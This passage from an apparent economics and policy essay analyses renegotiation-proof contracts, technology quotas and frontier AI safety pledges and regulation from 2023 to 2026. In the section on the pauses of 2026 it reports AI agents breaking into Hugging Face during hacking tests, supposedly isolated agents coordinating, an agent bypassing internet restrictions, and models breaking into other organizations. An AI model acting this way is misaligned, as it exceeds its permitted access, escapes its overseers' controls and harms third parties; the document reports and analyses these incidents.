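### Commitment for one period at a time

Under both tests, a firm can refuse new terms and keep its existing ones. In *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, Doval and Skreta (2020) study a designer that can bind itself only for the current period, as with the short-term contracts that produce the ratchet effect. There is no long-term contract to renegotiate, so instead of renegotiation-proofness they require the designer's terms in each period to be the best for it given its beliefs at that time.

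Such a designer may do better by not learning the firm's costs at once, as the two-cost example showed. Doval and Skreta prove that the designer can obtain every possible equilibrium result with one form of procedure. In this procedure, the firm truthfully reports its type in private, only a belief about that type is published, and the current terms depend on the published belief.

In that example, an independent auditor could keep the regulator as uncertain as it was when some low-cost firms chose the high-cost contract. The firm tells the auditor its cost, and the auditor announces "high" for every high-cost firm and for four in five low-cost ones. A regulator that hears "high" believes there is a 4/9 chance that the firm's costs are low. In the next period it will ask a firm that claims high costs for 4.4 units, its best choice given that belief. The auditor's rule has to account for this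 reaction, and it fails if the auditor shows the regulator the cost the firm reported.

The four approaches differ in what they protect and in which new terms they take seriously.

| Approach | What the firm keeps if it refuses | New terms that count |
|---|---|---|
| Neeman and Pavlov | The mechanism's outcome | Any that both sides would accept |
| Strulovici | Its current contract | Those that a particular series of offers produces |
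| Gretschko and Wambach | Its current contract | Those that would themselves last |
| Doval and Skreta | Nothing beyond the current period | Whatever suits the designer best next period |

Neeman and Pavlov's test suits drafters who cannot predict how renegotiation will go. If drafters know that the regulator will make every offer, they can safely include terms that fail the test.

### A firm that can prove only what it has

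A regulator can avoid some of this guesswork if the firm can produce evidence. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2023), in *Direct Implementation with Evidence*, define evidence as something that a party can produce in some states but not in others, such as the record of a successful trial. Evidence therefore rules out every state in which the party could not have produced it. This can help identify the state even if each party's preferences are the same in every state, so that their choices alone reveal nothing about it.

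Banerjee and colleagues ask when two parties who know the state can write a renegotiation-proof contract that works whatever their preferences. For every two states that call for different outcomes, one of these conditions must hold:

- One party can prove which of the two states is the true one, whichever it is.
- In one of the states, both parties can prove that it is the true one. In the other, neither can.

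Suppose a firm may have a cleaner process. The firm can prove that it has the process but not that it lacks it, and the regulator cannot prove either. The agreement should charge the firm 10 if it has the process and nothing if it doesn't.

The contract has to set the payment, *x*, that the firm makes if it denies having the process and the regulator insists that it does. Both parties can make these claims in either state, whether or not the firm has the process. The payment must be at least 10 to stop the firm from denying a process it has, and at most 0 to stop the regulator from falsely claiming that it has one. No payment satisfies both conditions, so no renegotiation-proof contract exists. If the parties could not renegotiate, the contract could also make both of them lose money when they disagreed. Banerjee and colleagues show that it would then be enough for at least one party's evidence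 to differ between the states.

If the regulator can also demonstrate the process when it exists, perhaps by running its own tests, the second condition holds and a simple contract works. Each party says whether the firm has the process. A party pays the other a fine of 11 if it cannot produce the evidence it would have if its claim were true, and 22 if the other disproves the claim. A regulator that falsely accuses the firm of having the process has no test result to show, so it pays 11 to gain at most 10. A firm that falsely denies having the process pays 22, more than it could gain from the lower charge and any fine it received. All the money stays between the two parties, so there is no waste for them to avoid by renegotiating.

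One-sided evidence is still useful when the firm wants to reveal what it can do. In the earlier service example, the contract could pay 20 for delivery with proof of the improvement and 10 without it, so the firm would earn an extra 10 by investing 7. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers contracts that must work for any preferences, including those of a firm that would rather hide its evidence. A rule that tightens a firm's limit once it can do better gives the firm a reason to hide that evidence.

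Banerjee and colleagues also describe a developer and an environmental organisation who both know whether a project poses a low, medium or high threat. Both can prove a high threat. Only the developer can prove that a medium threat is not low, and neither can prove that a low threat is low. Their theorem implies that a renegotiation-proof agreement could treat a high threat differently, but would have to treat low and medium threats the same.

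### A quota for a technology that may be harmful

No one can produce evidence of something that is still unknown. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, consider a technology that is either beneficial or harmful. A firm develops it in steps that cannot be undone and privately learns about it along the way. The regulator does not know what the firm will learn, or how quickly. It can charge a fee that depends on how far the firm develops the technology, but not on whether the technology turns out to be harmful, which may become clear only much later. At any given level of confidence that the technology is beneficial, the firm wants to develop it further than the regulator would like.

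In an invented example that fits these assumptions, the technology is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful. If the firm stops at level *l*, a beneficial technology is worth 10*l* to the firm and another 10*l* to the public. A harmful one costs the firm *l*² and the public 4*l*². If nobody learns anything about which type it is, the firm would like to stop at 5 and the regulator, acting for the public, at 1.25. The combined expected gain of the firm and the public is largest at 2.

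Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a flat fee with a hard quota gives the regulator the best worst-case result across everything the firm might learn. In the example the quota is 2 and the fee is 8, the firm's expected gain at level 2 if it learns nothing. The table compares this with the same fee and no quota. In the second and third rows, the firm either discovers at the start that the technology is harmful and stops, or becomes more confident and goes ahead.

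| Firm's confidence if it goes ahead | Level it reaches without a quota | Regulator's expected gain without a quota | Regulator's expected gain with a quota of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (it learns nothing) | 5 | −17 | 10 |
| 2/3 | 10 | −42 | 14 |
| 9/10 | 45 | −217 | 17.1 |

Without a quota, the regulator loses more as the firm gains better grounds for its confidence. The firm is wrong less often, but it develops the technology so much further that each mistake does far more harm. Only a physical limit on development would stop the losses from growing.

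No scheme can guarantee the regulator more than 10, because the firm may learn nothing. The total gain is then at most 10, and the firm will not take part at a loss. Under the quota, anything the firm learns can only help the regulator. If bad news makes the firm stop before 2, the regulator, who is more cautious, would also have wanted it to stop. Otherwise the firm stops at 2. Averaged over everything the firm might have learned, the public's gain at 2 equals what the regulator expected at the start.

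The fee stays flat below the quota because a rising fee could make the firm stop when the regulator would prefer it to continue. A constant tax on each step would not replace the quota. In the worst case, bad news arrives just often enough that its absence keeps the firm willing to continue. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider this pattern natural for technologies with rare but extreme harms, such as a pandemic or a market crash, because each period without a disaster makes the technology look safer.

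The exact quota depends on how much the regulator values the fee revenue. If it counts a unit of revenue as a tenth of a unit of public benefit, the quota in the example falls to about 1.34, close to the regulator's preferred level.

### When the quota should move

A fixed quota makes sense while the regulator learns nothing. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that if the regulator does learn, the quota should adapt, but only to changes in the regulator's own beliefs. They compare the scheme to a regulatory sandbox, in which firms can test products under lighter rules within set limits. By 2020 regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had adopted sandboxes for financial technology.

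Suppose a public trial at level 1 is equally likely to leave everyone three-quarters or one-quarter confident that the technology is beneficial. After a good result the quota rises to 6, and after a bad one the firm must stop at 1. If the regulator announces this rule at the start, it can charge a fee of about 18.9 and raise its guarantee from 10 to about 23.1. The firm may have learned more than the trial shows, but claiming so does not change the quota.

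Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator will keep to the scheme it announced. They observe that the regulator and a firm with strong grounds for confidence could both gain by exceeding the quota, but their main analysis does not allow renegotiation.

If neither side has learned anything, the quota is safe from renegotiation because it maximizes the total gain, so any change that helped one side would hurt the other more. But private learning can make a change attractive to both sides, so the quota is not renegotiation-proof. Suppose the firm has reached level 2 and the regulator offers to raise the quota to 6 for a further fee of 16. If the firm expects to learn nothing more, it accepts only if it is at least two-thirds confident. The regulator breaks even when the firm's confidence is exactly two-thirds and gains when it is higher. If the firm is 90% confident, it gains 16.8 and the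 regulator gains 39.2.

The regulator still has its guarantee of 10, because an extension at this price never leaves the regulator worse off on average than stopping at 2, whatever the firm has learned or will learn. This holds even if the firm expects the offer from the start. In effect, the regulator has replaced the hard quota with a steeply rising fee, which Koh and Sanguanmoo say can serve the same purpose.

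If the firm bargains the price of an extension down to 10, it will accept even when it is only 60% confident, and the regulator then expects to lose about 17 compared with stopping at 2. A regulator that thinks most firms are well informed might take that risk. To protect its guarantee, though, it has to refuse to lower the price, which may be harder than refusing every request for an extension.

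The regulator may also be tempted in the other direction, to lower the quota from 2 to 1.25 once it has collected the fee of 8. This would gain the regulator about 1.1 and cost the firm about 2.5, so the firm would never agree, and the regulator would have to impose the change unilaterally. A firm that expected this would not pay the fee of 8.

### Rules that firms may want

In these models the firm would always prefer a looser rule. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe a case in which firms can benefit from a binding rule. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use. The regulator first sets a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The companies then agree on how to share the revenue, the developer invests, and then the specialist does.

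In the simplest version, safety is the only quality that matters, and customers pay more for a safer product. Suppose revenue is twice the final level of safety and the companies share it equally. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table shows what happens under different minimums.

| Minimum level of safety | Developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
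|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 for the specialist's product | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1 for the developer's model | 1 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 1 for the model and 2 for the product | 1 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without a rule, each company invests too little because it pays the whole cost of its own work but receives only half the revenue. A weak minimum for the specialist alone makes the product less safe than no rule, because the developer can leave all the safety work to the specialist, which has to reach 0.9 anyway and still makes a small profit. Laufer and colleagues find that this happens in a wide range of cases, provided that without regulation the developer would invest something in safety and the specialist would make a profit.

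Requiring both companies to invest a minimum amount in safety can make the product safer and both companies more profitable. Laufer and colleagues call such regulation a commitment device because it binds each company to an investment that pays off only if the other invests too. A promise between the companies would need another form of enforcement, because the developer could raise its profit by cutting its contribution.

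The regulator in this model sets the minimums once and penalizes any violation strictly. In the example, the companies have no joint reason to ask for different minimums, because 1 and 2 give them the largest total profit. Each might seek an exemption for itself, but the other would object. But if the regulator wants an even safer product and sets minimums of 1.5 and 3, each company earns 0.75, the same as with no regulation, and both would rather return to 1 and 2. Both companies would then put the same pressure on the regulator that American car makers put on Congress in the 1970s.

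## Company safety policies and voluntary pledges for frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Developers of frontier AI have made most of their safety promises without a regulator to enforce them, unlike the companies in Laufer and colleagues' model. In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to voluntary commitments at the White House. In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to a second set at a summit in Seoul.

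Anthropic published a detailed policy of its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which it described as one way of meeting the commitments it had made that July. President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

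| Pledge | Main promise | Trigger | Who judges | Who may amend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Test models before release, guard unreleased ones against theft, help people recognize AI-generated content | A model more powerful than any available in mid-2023 | Each company | No procedure; ends once regulation covers the same issues |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Publish a safety framework, and stop work on a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks tolerable | Risk thresholds that each company sets | Each company | Each company, for its own framework |
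| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Add stricter safeguards, or stop training and deployment until they are ready | Capability thresholds | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic's board |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Keep existing safeguards and report on risks; delay only in limited cases | Anthropic's own lead, or its rivals' safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic's board |
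| OpenAI, since April 2025 | Add safeguards before release and, for the most dangerous capabilities, during development | "High" and "Critical" capability levels | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal group | OpenAI |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Set up internal controls, an outside audit and a board committee | None | The company and its auditor | No procedure |

None of these pledges carries a penalty, so a company that breaks one mainly risks its reputation. Anthropic has gone furthest in setting up a procedure for breaches. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lets employees report breaches anonymously and requires the company to inform its board of any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk. The policy allows Anthropic to tell the public as well but does not require it.

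The White House commitments were a stopgap, in which the companies promised to run tests without saying which results would prevent a release. In Seoul they went further, agreeing to define the risks they would consider intolerable and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below that level. But because each company set its own thresholds, a company about to cross one could raise the threshold without breaking its commitment.

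### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards once a model reached certain capabilities, such as being able to help people create dangerous weapons. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. When Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy, it explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models they would cover. If the safeguards were not ready in time, the company would pause by default. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" if its safeguards could not keep the risks acceptable.

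Maskin and Tirole's contracts also leave actions undefined and need a fallback that will always be possible. A pause will always be possible, whatever future models can do, but it may be very expensive for the company.

Anthropic had also allowed itself exceptions. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless developer coming close to causing a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

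In May 2025 Anthropic kept its promise by activating ASL-3 safeguards, which include software that screens users' requests and the model's answers. In the same month it unilaterally narrowed the standard, so that it no longer had to protect its models against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft and that they added little to the risk.

Anthropic had also changed terms after failing to meet them. Its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline and had not designed some tests to show the safety margin that the policy specified. These breaches were minor, and Anthropic disclosed them itself, but it responded by extending the testing interval to six months and replacing the fixed margin with a more general requirement.

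### What changed in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry. On its own, Anthropic will maintain at least its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, publish goals for improving its safeguards, and report on its models' risks every three to six months. It describes the goals as "not hard commitments." More demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop governments from stealing its models, are now recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

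Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving models it calls highly capable. If it has a clear lead over its competitors, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has the lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

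In other cases, Anthropic may go ahead with a model even if it considers the risks high, but it must explain why. If the explanation relies heavily on risks that other developers already create, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

Anthropic also changed the thresholds. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. On 10 February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, it dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

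Anthropic revised its definition of this threshold in April and again in July. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the threshold is reached if Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause of much of the increase. The threshold is not reached if AI tools greatly accelerate research but other factors keep overall progress steady. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

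Some later changes made the policy stricter. In April, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. It also added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where it had not promised to.

All these changes were unilateral. The board must consult the Trust about amendments but does not need its consent, and Anthropic can publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect. Rubinstein and Wolinsky showed that a delay before new terms can take effect may help an agreement hold, but Anthropic's policy requires no delay.

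### Capabilities, rivals or regulation

Anthropic gave three reasons for abandoning the old structure. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

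The political climate had also turned against regulation, so Anthropic could not count on the government to act once a threshold was crossed. Anthropic might also need safeguards that no single company could put in place. It cites the research organization RAND, which judged that it was "currently not possible" to secure a model against top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers.

Anthropic's argument about rivals was mainly a forecast. Its policy argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, but adds that "this situation has not yet arisen." According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive spoke as if it had, and saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." The old exception already covered a rival that passed a threshold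 without safeguards, so Anthropic did not need a new policy for that case alone.

New capabilities probably explain the timing, because they brought Anthropic closer to having to keep the demanding parts of its promise. But Anthropic could still have kept the promise by pausing. It did not want to pause because it expected other developers to continue, and regulation covering every developer would have removed this concern. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the lack of regulation was therefore the main cause. However, a company that only wanted to avoid losing business could have made the same decision and given the same reasons.

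### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defends the new policy, whose development he led. He points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself not to change course later.

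Others had taken the promise more literally. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic has abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. He also notes that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made them. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader quoted an earlier description of such policies, which said that a developer would delay "if needed" to get its safeguards ready. The reader thought it would be odd to read this as "unless other groups are not also delaying."

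Williams and Freund were also critical at first. The old promise made it more embarrassing to deploy a model without adequate safeguards, and they think an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. They add that Anthropic had failed to correct the impression that the promise was binding. They worry that other companies, many of which modeled their policies on Anthropic's, will now weaken those policies.

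On balance, though, Williams and Freund prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it would not keep. They also report an argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit crossing a threshold, since that would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. Regulated firms hide low costs for a similar reason under the ratchet effect. Anthropic can now report a high risk without having to stop, so it has less reason to understate it. But it still sets its own goals and grades its own progress. It has to submit a report to outside review only if the Trust asks for a review, or if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information.

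Anthropic did not breach its old policy by adopting version 3.0, because the old policy allowed amendments. Anthropic made the change unilaterally, since nobody who had relied on the old terms could hold it to them. The change is harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic had also accepted, because they contain no exception for competition. Anthropic could reply that it was free to set its own thresholds.

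The new policy also shows a limit of the renegotiation-proofness principle. Anthropic has replaced terms it expected to abandon with ones it expects to keep. The new terms should last longer but may produce less safety, just as the licence that nobody would renegotiate still gave the firm too little reason to invest.

### Promises that depend on a rival

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its own policy saying that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards" (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and assess that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective," presumably than its rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the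 time. OpenAI added the clause unilaterally, but if it ever uses the clause and meets these conditions, it will be following its published terms.

OpenAI starts with strong safeguards and may relax them if a rival behaves badly, while Anthropic, under its new policy, starts with weaker commitments and strengthens them if its rivals behave well. This difference matters even if everyone has the same incentives.

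In an invented example, two developers should each spend a year on extra safety work. If both do it, each gains 6. If neither does, each gains 3. If only one does, it gains nothing and its rival gains 8. These gains accrue evenly over the year. An unconditional promise to do the work is not believable, because the rival would skip the work to gain 8 instead of 6, and the company that made the promise would then rewrite it to gain 3 instead of nothing.

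Both companies could instead promise to do the work unless the other skips it. A company that skips it gains at a yearly rate of 8 until its rival notices, and 3 afterwards. If the rival notices after a fraction *x* of the year, the total is 3 + 5*x*, which is less than the 6 from keeping the promise if *x* is below 0.6. The promises therefore hold if each company can detect cheating within about seven months.

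If both companies promise to do the work only once the other has started, neither has to start. One could go first and hope the other keeps its promise to follow. If the other follows after *x* years, the first company gains nothing until then and 6 per year afterwards, for a total of 6(1 − *x*) over the year. This is more than 3 only if the other follows within six months.

Both kinds of promise depend on how quickly a company can find out what its rival is doing. OpenAI's clause refers to the release of a system, which is public. Anthropic's conditions concern the quality of other companies' safeguards, including those for unreleased models. Anthropic admits it will often know too little about competitors to be sure whether these conditions hold.

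### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). In early August, Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that more hacks by AI agents were coming to light.

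OpenAI then paused work on its models several times. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 18 August it announced that it had paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for deployment, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, it wrote the following month in *Path to Astra*.

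In September OpenAI imposed a broader pause. The Press Trust of India (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*) attributed the pause to an agent that bypassed internet restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the agent's training run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.

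A few days later, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

The pause of 7 August comes closest to carrying out agreed terms. Under the 2025 framework, a model with a Critical capability needs safeguards during development as well as before release. But OpenAI itself judged whether its safeguards were good enough. It classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, with limits on its use for hacking.

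The other pauses are harder to classify. OpenAI's framework defines its levels by what a model can do, and an attack on another company is an event, not a capability. After OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical, the failure of its controls in September gave the company a stronger reason under the framework to stop, but it still chose what to pause and when to resume. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that, after its own models had broken into three organizations, it also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It had promised to delay only in cases that depended on its competitors, so this pause looks voluntary too.

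### What a pause after an incident proves

A pledge binds a company if it makes the company do something it would not otherwise have done. Almost any company would want to stop and investigate after its product attacked another business. OpenAI also faced outside pressure by September, when Axios reported a Senate inquiry (*OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*).

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's pledges bind it. If a bound company would pause after an attack 95% of the time and an unbound one 80% of the time, seeing a pause should raise the observer's confidence that the pledges bind to only about 54%. A pause before any incident would be much better evidence. If a bound company would pause then 60% of the time and an unbound one 10%, the observer's confidence should rise to about 86%.

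By this standard, the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative than the two-week pause in August, because it followed internal tests and meant giving up a planned release. But it also came after two months of incidents, when another failure would have been especially damaging.

The pledges may still have had an indirect effect. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to develop safeguards sooner, and a company that already monitors its models and has someone responsible for their risks can pause more quickly. But the pauses do not show that OpenAI or Anthropic would stop if a threshold required it before any harm had occurred and while a rival was about to overtake them. The Hugging Face attack prompted restraint, but it also led OpenAI to plan unilateral changes to its safety rules, according to Axios.

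### An accord without thresholds

The White House accord fits on one page, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes. Each company agrees to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and to prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. It also agrees to have an internal team check these controls, to work with an outside auditor, and to put an independent board committee in charge of the whole process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not appoint the auditor and that companies share no common testing method.

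The auditor's task is to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended," as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company with weak controls could therefore pass if they worked as designed. Anthropic's yearly outside review has a similar limit, since it covers whether the company followed its procedures and not whether the results were safe.

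President Trump called the safety accord he signed with six AI companies "morally binding," according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), but it creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves."

The accord is the closest of these changes to a renegotiation, because the government and the companies both accepted new terms. But it is not clear that these terms replaced any old ones. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI made the 2023 commitments and were among the six companies that signed the accord in 2026. Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection also made the 2023 commitments but did not sign the accord.

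The accord should survive almost any change in technology, because no new capability would alter what the companies have to do. For the same reason, it gives no guidance on when a model is too dangerous to train or release. Its signatories acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

Anthropic and OpenAI keep their voluntary policies separate from the documents they publish to meet legal duties. OpenAI explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its obligations in California and the European Union, that its voluntary Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Each company can therefore revise its voluntary policy without necessarily changing its compliance document.

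## Statutes, codes and government contracts for frontier AI, 2024 to 2026

Governments have tried to set firmer terms for frontier AI than the companies' own policies, but public rules change too. President Biden's executive order on AI covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). Statutes and contracts are usually harder to change than executive orders.

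### How the EU can move its threshold

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. *Article 51* of the Act presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

Once a model meets the threshold, its developer has two weeks to notify the Commission's AI Office. The developer may argue that the model is an exception, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. But under Article 52, as reproduced by Hannes Snellman, the Commission can reject that argument, and it can designate other models on its own initiative.

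The European Commission must also amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology. It does this through a delegated act, a rule made under powers granted by the legislature. The Commission says it could change the number or add other thresholds. Parliament or the member states' governments can block a delegated act, but developers can't.

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out in more detail how developers can comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies. Under the Act, the AI Office is to encourage regular revision of such codes, and revising a code is easier than amending the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, withdrew the Commission's power to give codes formal legal approval. According to its recitals, codes have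 "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory complies with the law. Developers may still rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate.

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order developers to withdraw them, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus did not postpone these duties, as the law firm Steptoe points out in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

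### Why training compute stops tracking capability

Training compute is an attractive trigger because it is easy to verify. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, and developers plan them well in advance. For several years compute also predicted capability reasonably well, because models improved steadily as developers used more data and compute to train them.

More efficient training weakens this link. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) puts algorithmic improvement at about 400% a year. Suppose, more cautiously, that the compute needed for a given capability falls by three quarters each year. A dangerous capability that takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations today will take 5 × 10²⁴ in a year and 1.25 × 10²⁴ in two. The EU threshold would cover the first model with this capability but not later ones.

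Meanwhile, the largest training runs may be growing. If they quadruple each year from the same starting point, they will reach 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations in two years, and the threshold will cover many models no longer near the frontier. Over those two years, a regulator that wants to keep covering models with the dangerous capability has to divide its threshold by 16, while one that wants to cover only the most advanced models has to multiply it by 16. The Commission says it aims to single out the most advanced models, which suggests raising the threshold. Ball warns that an unchanged threshold would eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

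Developers can also improve a model after its initial training. Reasoning models gain much of their ability from later training and from computing for longer before they answer. Caputo doubts that Article 51, which counts the compute used for "training", can cover all of this without stretching its wording. He also notes that the Act regulates models, but the danger may come from systems built around them. The attack on Hugging Face, for instance, involved hundreds of agents working together, which the underlying model's training compute would not indicate.

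The Commission has closed one gap involving distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. Distillation takes little compute, but according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a developer that distills a model must also count the compute used to train the large one.

Caputo wrote when several companies had reportedly been disappointed by their largest training runs, and he acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether scaling up training had reached its limits. His criticism holds even if it hasn't, as long as developers have other ways to improve their models. Ball would regulate the company instead of the model. A company's identity changes less often than its training methods, and company-level rules could cover its internal work as well as the models it releases.

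### The EU postpones its high-risk rules

The AI Act also sets rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, and for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The first of these rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause, and a Commission spokesman ruled it out. But on 19 November the Commission proposed a delay in a package of changes, as described in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

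The Commission had first proposed that the rules apply a fixed time after it confirmed that technical standards and other support were ready, with final dates in case they never were. The legislature kept only the final dates, 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the old deadline, which Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* calls the very last minute.

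The official grounds for the European delay were that standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, and that keeping the old date would have made compliance much more expensive. American car makers, by contrast, won their first delay in the 1970s because the technology was not ready. The European case looks less like a hold-up by firms, since public authorities had caused part of the problem. But companies help write technical standards, so they were also involved.

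A company that prepared for the old date spent money earlier than it needed to, while rivals could wait for the standards. How much this cost is unclear, and the preparation may still be useful when the rules apply. A grace period that exempts systems already on the market may put companies that prepared early at a larger disadvantage. A company that lawfully sells one unit before the rules apply can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

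Suppose a company plans to launch a high-risk system in early 2027. Preparing early costs 10. If the company waits and the old deadline holds, it must comply in a hurry at a cost of 16. If a delay would let it comply later for 8, waiting is cheaper on average only if the chance of a delay is above 75%. If a delay would instead let it launch under the grace period and pay nothing, the threshold falls to 37.5%. The grace period also gives the company a reason not to improve its product, because a significant change would end the exemption.

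The legislature also used the Omnibus to tighten the Act by banning AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It cited the spread of this technology since the original law. Companies could lobby over either change, but the legislature didn't need their agreement.

### State laws that rely on companies' own policies

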